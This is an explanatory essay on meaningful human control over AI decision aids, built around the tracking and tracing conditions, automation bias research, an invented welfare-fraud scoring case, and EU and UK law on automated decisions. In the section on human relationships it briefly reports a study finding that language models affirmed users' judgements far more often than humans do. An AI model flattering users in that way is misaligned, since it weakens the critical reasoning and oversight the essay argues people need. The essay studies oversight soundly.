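# Meaningful human control over AI decision aids, and the risk to human moral reasoning

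## What are decision aids, and what does meaningful human control of them mean?

A decision aid, or decision-support system, is an AI system that provides information, ranks options or recommends a choice while a person formally decides. Doctors use such systems to read scans, employers to sort job applications, and military staffs to find targets. Meaningful human control is a standard for judging whether people actually control a system or do so only formally. They have such control when the system's effects respond to relevant human reasons and can be attributed to people who understand their part in them. The phrase comes from a dispute about weapons that select their own targets. The standard is in one respect harder to apply to decision aids, because a person with the authority to reject the advice is always present.

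### Advising and deciding

A system advises if its output has no effect until a person acts on it, and decides if its output takes effect without further human action. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons along roughly this line, in terms that have since come into civilian use. A weapon with a human "in the loop" can select a target but fires only on a human command. With a human "on the loop", it selects and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", it needs no human input. Because a decision aid only advises, its user is by definition in the loop.

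This arrangement looks safe, and there are good reasons to want it. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) traces its use in medicine to an ethical commitment that the expert should keep both the authority to decide and the accountability for the decision. The World Health Organization holds that final decisions should stay with humans, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk diagnostic systems. The person signing may also catch the machine's mistakes, and a patient harmed by one knows whom to ask about it. But these benefits depend on that person doing more than signing.

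In missile defence, human operators may have little control left over the decision to fire. Israel's Iron Dome detects an incoming rocket and sends a recommended response to an operator, who is formally taking advice but must decide almost at once whether to fire. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells, gives its operator a veto. Human Rights Watch quotes the robotic-warfare expert Peter W. Singer, who said that the operator has half a second to use it and that few operators want to challenge what they see as the machine's better judgement. Human Rights Watch therefore classifies a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is limited enough.

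Most doctors and officials have longer than half a second to decide. Their difficulty is more often automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence or one's own assessment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, describes how people using older, non-AI automation in settings such as aviation overlooked problems that the system failed to flag and acted on wrong advice. The report finds similar patterns with AI, including in medical diagnosis, and adds that automation bias discourages active reasoning and checking. The medical paper suggests that, over the years, the person nominally in the loop may become steadily less able to catch the system's errors.

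The strength of the bias is unsettled. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine experiments that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of those nine recruited online workers, who do many small tasks quickly and had no stake in the answer. The four that did not find it all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Switching to a machine's answer is also not necessarily bias, because it can be sensible when there is good evidence that the machine is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. Both groups changed their first answer most often when the researchers described the adviser as an AI algorithm, especially when it came with high confidence, though the differences between conditions were not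 statistically significant among the civilians comparable to the cadets. The cadets switched less overall and responded more to signs that confidence was justified, such as error rates and testing.

### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister assured the House of Lords that weapons "will always be under human control". Two years earlier the Ministry of Defence had written, in a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, that letting an aircraft fire on the strength of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and could be entirely legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) set the two statements against each other. Article 36, a British organisation that works for legal limits on weapons, pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, so that a promise of human control, left at that, rules out very little. It asked instead for *meaningful*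 human control over individual attacks, with three requirements:

- The operator and the planners have adequate information about the target area, the likely effects, and why any specific object has come up as a target.
- A human starts the attack by a positive action.
- Those who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

The first requirement already covers advice as much as firing, since a person or a machine has suggested the target. Article 36 also wanted a human involved for a reason unrelated to error rates. The laws of war forbid an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Nobody can state where harm becomes excessive, so deciding takes moral judgement. The organisation held that letting machines make such judgements would change the nature of the law, which depends on people who could break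 the rules and choose to keep them.

Governments took up the phrase quickly. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, give three reasons: it allowed for some autonomous functions, which a ban would not; non-specialists could understand it; and it let diplomats avoid the long-running dispute over what "autonomy" means. By May 2014 it had become a major theme at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, noted that year that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether the human was to control each attack, the weapon, or only its critical functions.

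Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warned that the term risked becoming a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" without a definition. They argued that the definition should exclude cases like that of a person in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb goes on, firing a weapon with each press. The person fires the weapon every time but has no meaningful control over it. Article 36 (2015) likewise told British members of parliament that control has to be more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

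The problem for the person in the room is a lack of information and of any chance to act on it, not dependence on machines. Horowitz and Scharre compare this person with a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too distant to see. The pilot knows about the target only through sensors and computers, and may decide in seconds. They still count the pilot as in control, because the pilot combines those readings with other knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether this attack is lawful and appropriate. On their account, operators need to make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to ensure that their actions are lawful, and be trained on a weapon designed and tested for effective control.

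They rejected a stricter proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. They replied that soldiers have fought without that since at least the catapult, and that we can't use a standard almost nobody has ever met to identify what is new about autonomy. This is a good reply, but it leaves open how much information is adequate, and much of the later argument about decision aids is over that question.

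The idea soon spread to civilian life. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued that road accidents, failures in health care and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. They proposed two general conditions for control: tracking, which ties a system's behaviour to human reasons, and tracing, which ties its outcomes to people who understand it. Veluwenkamp observes that the term is now common in many other contexts, and the handbook that Abbink and colleagues introduce covers cars, care robots and decision support alongside weapons. The original dispute over weapons continues. In November 2026 a UN conference again failed to agree on negotiating a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), and the International Committee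 of the Red Cross repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

A concern throughout this literature is the responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly answer because no person had enough knowledge or control. Such a gap can arise even when nobody behaves badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know exactly what their machine cannot do but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. Neither group both understands the machine's limits and feels responsible for its use. Blaming someone afterwards does not solve the problem, because it is unfair to blame people for what they had no real chance to understand or prevent.

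More human control is not always better. Abbink and colleagues caution against overrating it, because machines can be faster and more accurate than people, and self-driving cars do not drive drunk.

### An invented case: the benefits officer

Suppose a municipal officer reviews welfare payments. An AI system shows the officer a risk score from 0 to 100 for each claimant, and the officer decides whether to open a fraud inquiry. One claimant, a warehouse worker on irregular shifts, scores 70. Suppose too that the score is accurate, in that when the city investigates a hundred people who score 70, it finds incorrect payments in seventy cases. During an inquiry, the city freezes the benefit for six weeks, writes to the employer and calls the claimant in for an interview.

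Even if all those numbers are correct, the officer can still do wrong. An incorrect payment is not necessarily fraud, because someone whose hours change every week will sometimes report the wrong income in good faith. A score that predicts errors carries no information about intent. The other thirty people in the hundred have made no mistake and may fall behind with the rent. Whether the city may do that to thirty households to correct seventy files is a moral question, which the score's accuracy can inform but not settle. The officer may also never think of the milder option of phoning to ask for two payslips.

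An accurate score can still raise a problem of fairness. The score may be high because irregular work and frequent changes of address really do go with misreported income, but the inquiries would still fall mostly on people whose lives are already insecure. If the claimant asks why the city picked their file, "you scored 70" is not a reason that anyone could answer or dispute. An officer can also make the opposite mistake and clear the file because the claimant was polite on the telephone, which substitutes personal liking for a relevant reason.

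Some of these are plain errors. Others are judgement calls, decisions with more than one defensible answer, where the choice depends on the values or assumptions of whoever makes it. Kozlovski argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that discussions of meaningful human control have neglected the possibility that reasons, once weighed, do not favour a single option. Two conscientious officers could disagree about the warehouse worker, one giving more weight to public money and the other to the six weeks without income. If they see only a single number on a screen, both may fail to notice that there was anything to weigh.

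The officer is in the loop, because no inquiry opens until the officer clicks. But if there are two hundred files to clear before Friday, the officer's position begins to resemble that of the person in the room with the light bulb. A responsibility gap could also arise, since the developers never opened an inquiry, the manager only set the weekly target, and the officer couldn't have known what produced the 70.

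### Two senses of autonomy, two opposed claims

*Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) begins by separating two meanings of "autonomy". For engineers, it is a machine's capacity to run without human guidance. For moral and political philosophers, it is a person's capacity to govern their own life by their own values, here called personal autonomy. The two can vary independently. The officer's risk score has almost no autonomy in the engineer's sense, because it never acts. But it could reduce the officer's personal autonomy if the officer gradually stops consulting any values except those built into the score. It could also reduce the claimant's personal autonomy if an unexplained number upsets plans that depended on the benefit.

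Jonker and colleagues see a danger that AI, on its present course, will reduce human autonomy, endanger democracies and limit human rights. The charge against decision aids in particular is that they erode moral reasoning, the work of noticing, weighing and justifying moral considerations. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes how that could happen unnoticed. An aid may improve the joint results of person and machine while weakening what the person can do alone, and the person's continued presence can give a misleading appearance of oversight. An officer who has followed the score for three years may have excellent performance figures but no longer notice that a frozen benefit means unpaid rent. The claim that moral judgement fades in this way is so far an inference from research on memory, attention and problem-solving, and only experiments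 on moral judgement can settle it.

The opposite claim is that the right information improves people's moral reasoning. Jonker and colleagues propose that a person and an AI system monitor together how well a chosen value, such as fairness, is being upheld. They argue that such an aid could strengthen its user by revealing moral blind spots in terms the user can understand. A blind spot is a morally relevant consideration, or an inconsistency with one's own values, that a person fails to notice. They do not think people can manage this reflection alone, and one of their examples, a fraud-detection algorithm that goes through thousands of records every second, is close to the officer's work. They also would not leave the reflection to the machine, which may be unable to interpret values in context. Their own illustration is a hypothetical negotiation assistant, so the claim initially rested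 on a design and an argument, without a trial.

Such an aid might give the officer a line under the score showing that, over the past year, they telephoned first in most cases where the claimant wrote fluently, but opened an inquiry at once in most cases where the claimant did not. The officer would then have a fact about their own conduct and a reason to ask whether the difference was fair, though this would not settle what to do about the warehouse worker. The officer might think it over and decide differently, or might simply obey the new line as readily as the old score. A supervisor could not tell which had happened from the signed forms alone, and would need to see a week of files the officer had handled with the system switched off.

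## What conditions make a person's control over an AI adviser meaningful?

The city needs a list of conditions for meaningful control so that a supervisor who finds that the benefits officer has stopped weighing anything knows what to change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions, which they took from the philosophy of free will, and most later work builds on them.

### Tracking and tracing

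The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza held that people are responsible for an action when the process that produced the decision responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can block the response to reasons. An agoraphobic may see someone in the street who needs help, accept that they should go out, and still be unable to go. Brainwashing removes ownership, because the person then acts on somebody else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this theory to the machine, its operators and the surrounding rules, which they treat as a single decision-making process. They adapt responsiveness to reasons into a condition they call tracking, and ownership into one they call tracing.

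Tracking requires the whole system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. The test for "respond" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which looks at what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose a military unit uses some method to find out whether children are present at a target. The method tracks that fact if two statements hold:

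- If children were present, the method would report them.
- If no children were present, the method would not report any.

An AI adviser's good record does not prove that it relies on relevant features. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

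The officer's score could have the same defect, no matter how accurate it has been. The city could check this by taking a real file, changing only the number of recent addresses, and running the model again. If the score drops from 70 to 40, it depends on how often someone has moved, and it will mislead the office about anyone who moves often but reports their work hours correctly.

Whether a system responds to moral reasons needs a separate check. Suppose the warehouse worker is two months behind with the rent, so a six-week freeze would probably lead to eviction. That is a reason to telephone first, but it will not change the score, which predicts only incorrect payments. Tracking is a condition on the whole system, including the people in it, so the office can still meet it if the officer sees the arrears, has time to consider them and is free to choose the phone call. The office does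 not meet it if the officer sees only the score. Tracking is also a matter of degree. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats it as how closely a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons, which on this view matters more than how directly they operate the system.

The definition leaves open whose reasons count, as long as they are human. A system may follow the reasons of a legislator or designer without following those of its operator. The reasons may also be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control and the commander as culpable. By the same logic, a city that wanted to frighten people off benefits could have excellent control over its system. The conditions would ensure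 that somebody could answer for the policy, but not that the policy was right.

Tracking can also succeed at one level and fail at another. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system may respond perfectly to a person's proximal (immediate) reasons while missing the distal reasons behind them. The score helps the officer clear the next file, but it may not serve the city's reason for paying benefits, which is perhaps to keep people housed between shifts. Veluwenkamp would have systems track only normative reasons, those that really count in favour of an act, and disregard whatever merely motivates the person in charge. The same paper describes a problem with this proposal. Some normative reasons may hold for everyone, and a system that tracks those does not follow any particular person's reasons, so we cannot use tracking to decide whom to hold responsible.

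Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. They need not be at the controls when the harm occurs. A drunk driver who can no longer steer is still responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. A pilot ought to check before a flight whether the automation will let them do what they should in an emergency, and the designers ought to make that check feasible.

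The comparable moment for the officer is their first week in the job. If they never ask what the score measures, part of the responsibility for later mistakes traces back to that week. If they ask and the supplier refuses to explain, it traces to the supplier, or to whoever at the city signed the contract on those terms. The office fails the tracing condition when nobody in this chain both understands the system and knows they are answerable. A technical inspection can't establish this, because it depends on what people know and what they think their job is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore treat training and licensing as part of the design.

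### Four properties an engineer can work on

The two conditions give designers little guidance on what to build. To provide more, *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties. It came from a group at Delft that included van den Hoven and Jonker. One of its two test cases is close to the benefits office. It is a hiring system that scores video interviews on facial expression, word choice and tone of voice, then sends the employer a shortlist. The benefits office falls short on all four properties. The group regards each property as necessary and as a matter of degree, but does not think that all four together guarantee control.

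**A stated moral domain.** Engineers of self-driving cars already specify the roads and weather in which a car can operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want a boundary that also covers where a system *ought* to operate. A hammer, for example, can be used as a weapon but shouldn't be. In the office, the developers built the score to find incorrect payments, but the city uses it to open fraud inquiries. Nobody decided whether that use was acceptable or wrote down exceptions, such as households already in arrears.

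The person and the AI need **compatible representations** of the task, the situation and each other's limits. In hiring, the employer and the applicant may understand "competence" differently, and the system may represent it in a third way. In the office, the model's developers use "risk" to mean an incorrect payment, while the officer may take it to mean fraud.

**Ability and authority to match responsibility.** People should have authority only over what they can control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. The officer has full formal authority and will get most of the blame, but has only twelve minutes for each of the two hundred files in a forty-hour week. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give a similar example of a manager who has the final say over whom to hire but merely signs off the system's recommendations.

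**Links between outcomes and people.** Whoever makes a morally significant decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it (a forward link), and anyone examining an outcome should be able to find the human decisions that led to it (a backward link). The office's log records who clicked and when, but not who set the freeze at six weeks or who considered house moves relevant. A claimant who appeals will be able to trace the decision only to the officer.

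The city could relabel the score and keep a fuller log at little expense. Matching officers' ability to their responsibility would mean giving each officer fewer files, which could use up much of the money the city bought the system to save. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues set no threshold for how much of each property is enough and leave that to be studied case by case. This is reasonable, but it would also let a city make only the two cheap changes and announce that its officers are now in control.

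### Must people make every moral decision?

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) proposes that humans must be able to make all moral decisions, with enough time and information to do so, and that machines must make none. It defines a moral decision as one that affects human values, including privacy, safety and freedom as well as life.

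Machines may still carry out decisions that people have already made. A guided torpedo makes no moral decision when it hits, because a human made that decision at launch. The answer is less clear for a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain acoustic signature, or an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that no sharp line separates these cases, so experts have to judge whether the machine has some freedom in interpreting its orders.

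They add that the rule precludes "any autonomous machine behavior that influences the decision's outcome". Read literally, this would rule out every useful adviser, because advice that could never change a decision would be pointless. Even a ranking influences the outcome, merely by determining which file the officer opens first. Their own example of a system that sorts contacts into friendly and hostile shows the difficulty, since the system does not fire at anything but may lead people further down the chain to use force.

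On a weaker and more plausible reading, an aid may influence the outcome as long as people have settled the moral questions in its output beforehand. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control and contrast it with realtime control, which people exercise as the problem arises. They recommend using both, because prior control allows more time to think and realtime control offers better information about the case. On this reading, the risk score might satisfy the rule if the council had debated which features could count against a claimant. But a model that learned its own weights from old files contains choices that no person made. Whether its influence is acceptable then depends on whether its output varies with reasons that people would endorse, which is again the tracking condition. The stricter rule adds the requirement that people have time and information. Van Diggelen and colleagues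 warn that without these, the human becomes a scapegoat for faults in the design.

### What the overseer needs

The same questions look different from the chair of the person at the screen. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and work out what a person would need in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

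- *Causal power*: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including what would reduce the risk.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person actually wants to reduce the risk.

On their account, the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) together amount to moral responsibility, which gives the formula "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". A racist who supervises a university admissions system may meet all three, and so be fully responsible, and still make the outcomes worse.

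Causal power excludes what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that nobody reads. Self-control can fail when a job is so dull that no normal person could stay attentive. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore treats oversight partly as a problem of job design and recommends stimulating tasks and real autonomy for the overseer. The job also affects intentions. An officer with a weekly target has a reason to agree with the score, because agreeing is quicker. Having to justify their decisions can make people more careful, but Sterz and colleagues note that it may also backfire. An officer who must file a report whenever they depart from the score, and who suspects that "it felt wrong" will not be accepted as an explanation, may stop departing from it.

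Knowledge is the hardest of the four conditions to meet when the adviser is opaque. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) make the case in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* with the example of a hiring manager called Herbert. An accredited system recommends rejecting April, a Black applicant, because of a hidden bias, and Herbert follows the recommendation. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. People are responsible only for what they could have known they were doing, so Herbert is not responsible for the discrimination, and perhaps nobody else is either.

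Baum and colleagues then suppose that Herbert has placed April among his top three, for good but inconclusive reasons, and the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with April's profile soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so whatever he decides is arbitrary. Any adviser that doesn't explain its recommendations adds nothing when it agrees with the person, and leaves them unable to respond sensibly when it disagrees. Baum and colleagues conclude that the aid should state the considerations that led to its recommendation, as a human colleague would, so that Herbert can compare them with his own.

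Baum and colleagues concede that Herbert could simply go with whichever of them has the better record if records exist, but in hiring it is often hard to say afterwards who was right. The benefits office has a record for incorrect payments, so the officer may reasonably rely on the score there. But the officer still needs to know what the score is based on when deciding whether a freeze is justified, because the office has no record for that.

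Kozlovski points out that explanations generated by a second model may be plausible but not match how the first model works, and that a system with thousands of variables may have no small set of main reasons. Santoni de Sio, whom Kozlovski quotes, considers explainability neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps. That seems right about systems in general, where training and clear roles can do much to close those gaps. But it is hard to see what could replace a statement of reasons for someone who has to answer an adviser's objection within twelve minutes.

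### Fewer options, less responsibility

An aid can also take choices away. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the overseer's sense of responsibility in *Don't blame me*. They had 274 online participants supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights, each of which ran into difficulty. A sound signalled the handover, and ten seconds later six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable and greyed out the rest as unsafe. The tenth flight ended in a crash whatever the participant chose, so everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

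People who could select only one action felt less responsible than those in every other group. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six options. Ratings of the aid's developer did not differ significantly between groups either, so people with one option did not appear to shift responsibility to the developer.

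Accuracy over the first nine flights showed the same split. The one-option group was bound to do better than the others, because its members could err only by rejecting the correct action. Cutting the list from six options to two did not measurably improve accuracy. So the only design that made flights safer was also the one that weakened the overseer's sense of responsibility, which is a large part of the reason for having an overseer. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also ask whether the law should require a human overseer when safety requires removing that choice.

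The ratings measure how responsible participants felt, which may not match how much control they had. Nobody could have prevented the crash on the last flight, so by the standard of Sterz and colleagues, people with six buttons had only pseudo-options at that point. They still felt more responsible than people with one button. Having several buttons may be enough to make people feel responsible even when they can't change the outcome. Alternatively, because the questionnaire came after all ten flights, participants with more options had had more chances to crash through their own mistakes, and so may have had more to feel responsible for. Research on partly automated cars faces a similar problem, which *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) addresses by pairing measures of what drivers do with their reports of being in control.

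Onlookers appear to judge responsibility by a cruder rule than the philosophers do. *In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, reports two experiments with 780 people in total. Participants read about a patient who died after an AI triage system wrongly gave the patient low priority. They then rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse operating it, and the hospital's IT staff and board.

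In the experiment on loops, it made almost no difference whether the nurse had to approve each decision or only supervised and could step in. Taking the nurse out of the loop changed ratings of the nurse a great deal, and ratings of the IT staff and the board less. The other experiment varied whether the hospital's arrangements satisfied tracking and tracing. Failures to satisfy them shifted blame towards the IT staff and the board, but the effects were small, accounting for roughly 2 and 3 per cent of the variation in ratings. They had no detectable effect on the blame given to the nurse. This is bad for anyone in the officer's position, because poor design does not lead people to excuse the person at the screen, who may have had no real chance to know better.

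### Control as a relationship between people

These accounts all concentrate on a person and a machine, but Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends at least as much on relationships between people. Professionals learn partly by consulting and contradicting each other. A precise-looking score gives them less reason to ask a colleague, and agreeable chatbots may make them less tolerant of criticism. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than humans did. Oversight also depends on relations with developers, who need to see how the work is done, and with the people the decisions affect.

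Banks does not test the argument, but it exposes a gap in the four properties. An officer could have a well-labelled score, a complete log and enough time, yet never learn how an inquiry turned out for the family. A colleague who knows that the local warehouse issues its payslips late may also be the office's best check on the score.

### When reasons do not settle the matter

The officer's judgement calls point to a deeper difficulty for tracking and tracing, which Kozlovski calls "reasons underdetermination". This occurs when neither of two options is better, yet they are not equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz's example is the choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. If the two careers were equally good, it would be rational to toss a coin, but hardly anyone thinks it is rational to choose a career that way.

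This is a problem for tracking, because a system can follow the balance of reasons only if there is one. Designers can always invent weights. Kozlovski imagines a program that calculates the correct response to a mutiny by scoring justice, deterrence and reconciliation on a common scale. The program would produce an answer, but its precision would be fictitious. A risk score that also ranked claimants by how much they "deserved" an inquiry would have the same fault.

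Relying on an AI aid also makes decisions harder to explain. Suppose an aid recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B and cites A's age. This may show that the recommendation did not rest on a bad reason, which Kozlovski thinks may be enough for deciding whether to blame the doctor. But it does not explain why A's age should outweigh the factors that favour B. The doctor therefore cannot fully justify the choice, and the value judgement behind it may not be the doctor's own.

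Kozlovski suggests several solutions but doesn't choose one. An aid could flag such cases and leave them to a person, though if they are common it would often have nothing to recommend. Designers could fix a more precise criterion in advance, though it would be somewhat arbitrary. Or a person could commit to one of the options, which on Ruth Chang's theory would create a new reason for choosing it. An approach to control that doesn't rely on reasons might suit some systems, but Kozlovski doubts that it would suit many decision aids.

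The objection seems to me less damaging to advisers than to machines that act alone, since a person can still choose when the reasons don't settle the case. But that person has to know there is a choice. An interview study of physicians' attitudes to decision aids has the complaint in its title: *Many roads lead to Rome*, but the AI "only shows me one road". In the benefits office, the screen could show the phone call and the inquiry side by side, with the reasons for each, and mark the case as a judgement call.

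### Which decisions should an AI advise on at all?

CASSIS's *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, a University of Bonn summary of Scott Robbins's work, lists some of what the phrase might cover, from control over training data to control over whatever is meaningful in life. In *What machines shouldn't do*, Robbins argues that attempts to achieve meaningful human control have fallen short because people did not first decide what machines should be doing. He thinks we should not delegate evaluative outputs to machines, and that it makes sense to work on controlling an output only when it is of an appropriate kind.

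This would give the city a usable rule. The screen could display "payment probably incorrect," which is a prediction that someone can check, but it should not display "open an inquiry," which is an evaluation. The rule is harder to apply to terms like "high risk," which looks like a measurement but depends on somebody's decision about how much risk matters. The charge that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues skipped a step is a little unfair, because their moral domain explicitly allows for the conclusion that an AI system has no acceptable use in some setting. Still, they treat this conclusion as one possible result of the design process, and Robbins is right that a city that has already paid for the software is unlikely to reach it.

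According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), it is unclear which consequential decisions about their own work AI companies will reserve for people as AI agents become more capable. Anthropic is considering human review of "certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research, but has not said which. The paper calls for companies to disclose which decisions they reserve for people and whether the staff who make them examine what the agents propose or approve it without scrutiny.

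## What do law and military policy require of the person who decides?

A city must obey the law, but it need not meet the conditions for meaningful control that philosophers and engineers have proposed. In the European Union and Britain, how data-protection law applies to a decision depends on whether a person was really involved in it. The EU's AI Act adds duties for those who build and use AI systems. Military rules mostly cover weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. They largely do not cover systems that only recommend targets, although the people using those systems may have seconds to decide.

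### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person request human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

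Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a benefits officer clicks before each inquiry opens, the city can argue that the article does not apply. If that argument succeeds, the warehouse worker loses the right to contest the decision under it. Adding a person can therefore leave the claimant with less legal protection than full automation would. The EU's data-protection authorities tried to prevent this in their guidelines on the article, which require oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

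In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and supplies the result to lenders. A person whom a lender had refused asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges wanted to avoid a gap in which the duty to explain the score fell on the bank, which lacked the knowledge, and not on the agency that could explain it.

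The ruling probably applies to the benefits office if its officers nearly always follow the score, since a six-week freeze is clearly a significant effect. But the Court did not define "strongly", and officers who open an inquiry in 97% of high-scoring files may be obeying the score or may have examined each file and agreed. To tell which, a court would need to know how long they spend on a file and what else they look at.

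In 2025 the same Court made the duty to explain more concrete, in a case about the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The organisation has to describe the procedure it actually applied in a way the person can understand, and handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The Court suggested that the organisation could show how different personal data would have changed the result. The warehouse worker, for example, might learn that the score would have been 40 with fewer changes of address.

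Dutch courts have considered whether a nominal human review counts as human involvement. Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud, and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The Amsterdam district court accepted this as human involvement in 2021, but the court of appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that the staff's part had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what its reviewers knew or what qualified them to judge. A log of clicks would therefore be poor evidence of human involvement in the city's decisions. The city would have to show what its officers contribute, which is hard if each one has twelve minutes per file.

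### The AI Act's duty to design for oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers systems that only advise. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names and links particularly to systems that provide recommendations for human decisions.

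Article 14 addresses over-reliance unusually directly for a statute, but a person can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it. A provider could add a warning about over-reliance to the officer's screen and change nothing else. The article sets no rate at which overseers must catch errors, and legislators still have few experiments from which to judge what rate is realistic.

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In the opinion column *AI’s human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody has specified who these people are or how companies should comply. McClune cites contractors who graded model answers for OpenAI, several of whom reportedly lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. If the work is repetitive enough, an overseer may hand it to another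 machine, and a rule about qualifications will not prevent that.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. For about another year, then, a claimant in an EU city has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

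### Britain's test of "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR's Article 22 after leaving the EU, but Articles 22A to 22D replaced it in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, an organisation must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. A decision with only nominal human review therefore counts as solely automated under the statute's wording. The Dutch appeal judges had to reach the same result by interpretation.

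In other respects the new law is looser. The old article prohibited significant automated decisions unless an exception applied, whereas the new ones generally permit them. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D allows a minister to set by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. A minister could use this power to set a minimum standard of review, or to declare a quick glance sufficient.

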